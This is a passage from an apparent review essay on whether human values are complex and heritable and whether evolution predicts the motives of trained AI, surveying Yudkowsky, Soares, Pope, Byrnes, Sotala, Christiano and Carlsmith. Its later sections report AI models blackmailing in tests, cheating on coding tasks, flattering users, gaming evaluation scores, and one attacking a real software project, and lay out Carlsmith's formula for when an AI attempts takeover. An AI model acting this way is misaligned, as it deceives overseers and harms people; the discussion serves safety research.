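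This changes what the complexity of value means for someone trying to build an AI. Let *R* be the inherited recipe for learning and reward, *E* everything a person experiences, and *V* the adult's values. If *R* and *E* together determine *V*, then

*K(V)* ≤ *K(R)* + *K(E)* + a small overhead,

where *K* is again the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. A short recipe can therefore produce very complicated values, because a lifetime of experience supplies the detail. Designers might not need to write *V* down if they could copy *R* and provide a suitable upbringing. They would still need to get both right, since the same recipe can produce different values in a different life.

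### Does heritability refute shard theory?

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls shard theory a relatively blank-slate view and thinks twin studies contradict it. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits from 2,748 papers found an average heritability of 0.49. Another 2015 analysis found a heritability of about 0.40 for the main personality traits. Miller treats personality as partly a matter of values. Agreeable people, for example, place more value on friendship and compassion.

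Heritability is a ratio:

*h²* = variation that comes from genetic differences ÷ total variation in the trait

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a particular population comes from genetic differences, not how much of the trait is inborn. Nearly everyone has genes for building two eyes, so most differences in the number of eyes come from accidents, and the heritability is close to zero. Cosmides and Tooby say in their primer that complex adaptations usually have low heritability because everyone has the genes for them. So a heritability of 0.49 can't show that people inherit a circuit for a particular value.

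Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in values. Shard theory is about how they do so. Turner's example is mathematical ability, which is heritable although human ancestors had no use for algebra. Genes could affect it by changing how certain brain regions connect or how fast they learn. Inherited differences in reward could likewise lead people to different political opinions without any gene for a particular opinion.

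Miller also objects that genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. Selection keeps whatever genes happen to build a more successful animal, which is how it produced the spine and the retina. Turner agrees that selection can make people avoid death, but asks what developmental recipe achieves this. A spine grows in the same place in everyone, but a concept of death may form in different neurons in different people, and young children don't have one.

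Miller and Turner disagree less than they first appear to. In the discussion of his essay, Miller points out that Tooby and Cosmides had long argued that genes don't need to encode what the environment reliably supplies. For example, they don't need to encode gravity, because every child will see things fall. On that view, selection can shape a trait that people learn. Miller and Turner still disagree about how much we can learn from an evolutionary account of a value's function without explaining how the brain acquires that value.

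### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with Turner that genes can't point directly at learned concepts. He also finds twin studies compelling and thinks people inherit a large set of drives. In *Two Subsystems*, an essay last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain accordingly.

The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex. Its main structure is inherited, but its detailed settings start out random, so its early outputs are useless. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reactions and sends the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Humans and squirrels can have similar learning algorithms and still want different things, because a human's steering subsystem might reward high status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

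Byrnes thinks this explains why the brain processes vision twice. A dark shape expanding overhead is often an attacking bird, and mice apparently inherit a circuit that makes them run from one. Genes can't attach that reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because it isn't known in advance which of them will learn to recognise birds. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder visual system. The cortex can learn things that no inherited detector could cover, such as the look of one particular tree.

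He estimates that the inherited reward system would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. He also complains that shard theorists call all these likes "values". Genes probably contribute to his sense of beauty, and so to his fondness for the Charles River, though nobody thinks there is a gene for liking that river. A first kiss on the riverbank would also have added to his fondness for it.

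Byrnes's distinction supports the argument that value is fragile. Boredom and sympathy, two of Yudkowsky's main examples, look more like inherited drives than like a fondness for a river. Byrnes believes that some capable, intelligent people, such as high-functioning sociopaths, lack some of the usual social instincts. If he is right, a mind can lack an important part of human motivation and still be intelligent. The same could be true of an AI with a human-like learning system and one missing drive, however short the recipe was.

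Social instincts are also the hardest part of Byrnes's model to explain. Insults can be words, looks or emails, so no simple detector could recognise them all. In the latest version of his paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), he proposes that several mechanisms work together, including crude visual detectors in the brainstem, signals that force a person to pay attention, and learning in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. He calls the account a sketch, and it leaves much of the argument about indirect routes from genes to values unproven.

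*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) offers some anatomical support for the division. Recent maps of the mouse brain show the most types of nerve cell in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more cells but mostly repeats the same types. Byrnes's model would predict this, since a general learner can grow by adding copies of its parts, while swallowing, thirst and fear each need their own circuits. But the review interprets existing maps and does not test the model against a rival, and a region with few cell types could still inherit detailed wiring.

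If Byrnes is broadly right, Tooby and Cosmides were more accurate about human motivation than about human reasoning. People might inherit anger at being cheated and learn most of what they need to recognise a cheat. The card experiments are compatible with this, though they don't establish it.

### How much do people share?

People could all share the same complex mental machinery, as in the argument for psychological unity, and still grow up with different values if much of that machinery learns.

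Even basic visual perception varies between societies. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A reader of Turner's essay pointed to a 1966 study by Marshall Segall and colleagues that measured the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Segall and colleagues suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with square corners. Their explanation may be wrong, but differences this large in something so basic make it risky to assume that more complicated judgements are universal.

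Genetic differences can matter too. In "The Psychological Diversity of Mankind" (2010), Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, challenged the community's belief in humanity's psychological unity. He drew on *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa. They argue that selection can change the strength of existing adaptations much faster, as it has in dog breeds, which share nearly all their machinery but differ greatly in temperament. In "Problems in evolutionary psychology", from the same year, Sotala warned amateurs against armchair evolutionary explanations. Both points apply to arguments that treat a familiar feature of human life as part of a fixed design.

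Selection can even maintain a mixture of temperaments indefinitely. Suppose animals compete for food worth *B*, and an injury in a fight does harm *C*, which is larger than *B*. When two aggressive animals meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning the food or getting hurt. An aggressive animal takes all the food from a mild one, and two mild animals split it equally. Aggression is the better strategy when it is rare, because most opponents give way, but it loses that advantage as it spreads. The two strategies do equally well when the aggressive share of the population is *B/C*. If *B* is 2 and *C* is 8, that share is 25%.

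This model doesn't require two inherited types of animal, since the same balance holds if every animal is aggressive a quarter of the time. If there are two types and they differ in complicated ways, the difference probably depends on a simple genetic switch between programs that everyone carries, as with the sexes. Frequency-dependent selection can therefore maintain differences in personality without contradicting Yudkowsky's claim about complex machinery. A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* found another gap in that claim. If gene B needs gene A to work, and only 20% of the population has A, selection for B is a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A. That may still be enough for B to spread, provided B does no harm when A is missing.

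Culture adds differences between people that need no genetic cause. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, a chapter for a forthcoming handbook, Nettle and Heintz reject the idea that more cultural variety means less influence from evolution. Evolved mechanisms respond to local conditions, which include other people's behaviour. As people copy and alter a tradition, it tends towards forms that suit human minds. For example, tunes become singable and moral systems become acceptable to people.

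Nettle and Heintz's account explains how a shared psychology can produce different cultures, but it predicts little about how far their values will differ. It allows for both customs that nearly every society develops independently and customs that psychology hardly constrains. Evolutionary psychology is therefore compatible with evidence of moral variety, but it doesn't guarantee that moral differences are shallow.

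People who share all their drives can still want incompatible futures. Two people might both value novelty and security, but one might care twice as much about novelty. Both would reject a future with neither, but they would choose different futures if more novelty meant less security. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily settle this disagreement, so coherent extrapolated volition could leave it unresolved.

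In 2008, a reader made a related objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that human nature can't settle a moral dispute between two people because both of them have it. Speaking of "human values" as if everyone shared one set is reasonable shorthand for things that almost everyone would hate to lose, and nearly everyone would consider an AI that destroyed those things a disaster. But the shorthand poorly describes a complete goal for an AI, because someone would still have to decide whose priorities to follow where people differ.

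## Does human evolution show what trained AI systems will want?

The evolution analogy is an argument about whether a trained AI would want what its designers specified. Natural selection favoured genes by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness, yet it produced people who want food, friends and music. In the same way, developers who train an AI towards a target may get an AI that wants something else. This could happen even if the target were only to make paperclips, so the argument is separate from complexity of value, which concerns how much a designer would have to specify.

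In the Sequences, Yudkowsky used the gap between fitness and desire mainly to explain people. By 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he was using it to predict the results of machine learning. He wrote that even intensive training on an exact, simple measure doesn't make an AI pursue that measure in new conditions. The same year, Nate Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He also used humans as an example, because they invented condoms even after becoming clever enough to reason about fitness.

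Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They rely less there on the fragility of value. Yudkowsky's reason, quoted in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), is that current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and novelty but not music. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but lead to very different outcomes when an AI pursues them to the limit.

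### The argument at its strongest

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. A program measures how well the network does on an example, then nudges billions of internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have improved the result. Nobody writes a goal into the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, that gradient descent and natural selection both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

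Several motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI assistant might help people because it wants them to do well, because it wants high ratings, or because it likes a certain kind of conversation. If all three motives lead to the same answers in training, they earn the same score, and the network may develop whichever was easiest to reach from its earlier state. The difference appears later, when the AI has options it lacked in training, much as ice cream and contraception gave people new ways to satisfy old desires. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

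Human evolution is a single example. It shows that optimising for a target doesn't guarantee a mind that wants that target, but it can't show how often such mismatches occur or how large they tend to be.

### Did humans fail evolution's test?

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness measures selection and was never its target. He imagines breeding moths for a pale colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all of the palest moths, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the darkest, which leaves 36, 36 and 8. If each passes on 100 gene copies, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark, so

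fitness of the light gene = 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45

fitness of the dark gene = 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. In the wild, selection also favours different traits at different times. Soot in industrial England gave dark moths an advantage, which pale moths regained when the air became cleaner.

Sotala thinks selection shaped people to want sex, to want children and to look after them, among other things, and that most people still want these things. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. A reader objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and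 hard on the body. Sotala concludes that an AI trained towards one constant target might stay closer to it than humans have stayed to their many shifting ones.

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that wild moths change colour because colour affects survival and reproduction, so survival and reproduction describe what evolution selects for better than any particular colour does. He also argued that an unchanged drive can lead to completely new behaviour. For example, people have always feared disease, but only recently could they wipe out smallpox. Similarly, an AI that helps people because it needs their approval might kill them once it no longer needs it, without any change in what it wants. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease, so human values have not changed beyond recognition.

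Sotala is right that people have kept most of the drives selection gave them. Whether this is good news about AI depends on which drives training produces. If human raters reward answers that look right, training favours a tendency to produce such answers. An AI could keep that tendency and still not be what its developers wanted.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution has a target and argues that humans hit it. By his estimate, humans have multiplied their genes more than 10,000 times as successfully as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually broke the link between desires and reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of intelligent species that had stopped breeding. He concedes that anyone looking back at this history must belong to a lineage that survived.

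Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene slightly lowers everyone's fertility. The gene spreads anyway, and may drive the species extinct. Cannell replied that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter.

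Even if he is right about that, the human population grew mostly under conditions in which wanting sex and loving children led to many descendants. That growth is evidence that those desires worked as substitutes for wanting fitness, but not that they will keep working. Birth rates have fallen as people have gained more control over whether they have children. One reader expected selection to correct this, since people who want more children will leave more descendants. But a correction that takes many generations is a poor model for AI, because developers would have to correct a powerful system before it could stop them.

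### Is learning within a lifetime a better comparison?

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training has no close equivalent of the genome. Genes build a brain that learns, and that learning produces most of what a person knows and wants. Gradient descent changes the AI's weights directly, so Pope thinks training resembles learning within one lifetime more than it resembles evolution.

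| Step | Human evolution | Training an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up | Genes build a brain with inherited rewards | Developers choose a design and usually start with random weights |
| Learning | The brain adjusts itself in response to rewards and wrong predictions | Gradient descent adjusts the weights in response to chosen examples and scores |
| Supervision | Selection can't step in when a person learns something that lowers fitness | Developers can test the model and change its data or rewards |
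| Keeping what was learned | Death erases it, except for what the person has passed on through culture | The weights survive, and people use the model that learned |
| Starting again | Gene frequencies shift slightly, and new brains learn from the beginning | Developers change the design or data for the next model |

Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. If culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times faster than through genes. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. AI developers already keep what a model has learned, so they have no equally large loss of learning to eliminate. He allows that AI might still advance abruptly by doing AI research, but says we can't learn from evolution what that would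 look like.

The same comparison changes how to interpret the ice cream example. In Yudkowsky's version, selection trained humans on the savannah, and modern life then put them in new conditions. Pope points out that no modern person was trained on the savannah. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, so the difference between them doesn't show what happens when a single trained system is put in new conditions.

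Carlsmith adds that selection could not have given people a desire for fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text before developers train it to be an assistant, so that training can build a motive around concepts the model already has. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat MIRI's reply to Barnett that understanding a value is not the same as having it, but Carlsmith says only that having the concept makes the motive more likely.

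In his 2025 review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI. But he thinks much of the worry remains if AI is compared with learning within a lifetime instead. In a discussion on LessWrong, he imagined a designer called Ev who sets out 100,000 years ago to build humans with high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning system and chooses their rewards by hand, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for eating sugar when hungry. She tests them on the savannah, makes adjustments and then leaves them alone.

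Ev's humans come to care about horoscopes, tattoos and video games. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. Each of her rewards was sensible, but she would have had trouble predicting the result.

The story meets Pope's main objection, because Ev designs the rewards for learning directly, as an AI developer can. But she also stops supervising her humans, who keep learning and inventing for 100,000 years. Byrnes expects some future AIs to have that kind of freedom. His story is a serious warning about those AIs, but it is less relevant to a model whose weights no longer change and whose makers can withdraw it.

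His review also discusses why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its good motives. People can tell whether ideas are consistent, so they can keep learning without a teacher. They also discover many of their mistakes from the results, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. Preferences aren't corrected in this way, so someone can go on preferring chocolate to grandchildren.

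### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because developers can steer the process. If people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would succeed across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until humans were far beyond their present abilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same comparison.

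In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by the rationalist writer Zack Davis, a pessimist points to breeding experiments with surprising results. Experimenters who selected for small insect populations got insects that ate larvae. Others who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. An optimist answers that the experimenters could have predicted this by thinking about what they were rewarding. Fitness gives one crude signal, whereas developers can show a network billions of examples of what they want.

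The pessimist is unmoved, because training on human approval favours whatever seems good to people. He suggests that a survivable future might require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which would happen by chance about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or once in 10³⁰. Training data contains far more than 100 bits, but it is hard to get examples that distinguish good motives from ones that merely look good. The optimist also doubts that the goals need to be so exact.

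Duncan Sabien, of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, uses tigers to illustrate the difficulty. A tiger is bright orange, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection never made it green. Developers may likewise be unable to see some features of an AI that could matter later. Davis objected that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, rather than picking at random from all those that fit the examples. He still thinks choosing the right examples is hard. Breeding therefore gives a reason to expect some control over an AI, but not over features its developers can't see.

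A paper from August 2026 argues that people select AI for usefulness, not dominance. This is a good argument against expecting AI to seek power because evolved animals do. It doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI would seek power because power helps with almost any ambitious goal, including useful ones that people set.

### What do AI systems show directly?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable prediction about the systems that exist before superintelligence. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book does list evidence of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. They are right that it is weak evidence of anything alien,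 but human-like behaviour isn't necessarily safe. One of the book's examples is a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and a superintelligence with Hitler's motives would be dangerous even though those motives are human.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly conversation reveals little about a model's motives, because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make people suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. But people trust the coworker partly because they know what humans are like and their own minds work the same way, which they can't assume about an AI.

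Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they argue, as Carlsmith does, that pessimists who count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour as a sign that it is easier.

An experiment supports the modest claim that training on a target can produce a different motive. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. A commenter on Sotala's essay considered this consistent, because the mouse did exactly what it had practised. Someone could have predicted it by looking at the training runs rather than the designers' intentions. The designers could easily have fixed the problem by moving the cheese around during training, but with a more complicated goal, they might not know which details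 to vary.

In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed motivated mainly by learning how it scored them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the modest claim, because developers wanted the agents to do the work and the agents apparently cared about the scoring. It gives little support to their claim that an AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict. It is unsurprising that agents trained on scores would care about scores, and Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, among the most plausible risks. The finding also comes from a single evaluation, and researchers had to infer the motive.

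### Could an AI with strange motives still be safe?

Carlsmith, who published his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, thinks trained AIs may well have alien motives. He also accepts for the sake of argument that a future optimised hard for such motives would be worthless. He argues that disaster still isn't inevitable, because people only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to escape human control in the situations it actually meets, not one they would trust to run the universe.

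Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always gain from more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but doesn't show that the reason wins. It also matters how content the AI is with its best safe option, how much it dislikes the means of taking over, and how much it fears failing. A simple model puts these together. The AI attempts a takeover only if

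*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *D* > *S*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *A* what it would gain, *F* the cost of failure, *D* its dislike of the means and *S* the value of the safe option. If *A* is 10, *F* is 5, *S* is 2 and *D* is zero, it tries once *p* exceeds 7/15, or about 47%. People can lower *p* by limiting what the AI is able to do. If *D* is 9, the AI never tries, even when success is certain.

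For this to work, the AI has to object to the act itself. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible might tell one now to prevent five later, whereas Carlsmith wants an AI that won't lie now. He doesn't think its reasons for refusing have to be human ones. Image classifiers, for example, can misclassify odd pictures that no person would get wrong, but they are still reliable enough for many uses.

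Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike its training, because it has more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could train an AI at the same level of ability it will have in use, and keep checking random samples of its work. He is more hopeful about moderately capable AIs than about superintelligence. Even so, he calls relying on alien motives extremely dangerous, partly because they are harder to predict and partly because an AI pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover.

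Carlsmith's proposal depends on cases like Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, described earlier. The model's apparent motive, finishing the task, was hardly alien, but it was enough to lead to the attack because the model was not firm enough in refusing such actions.
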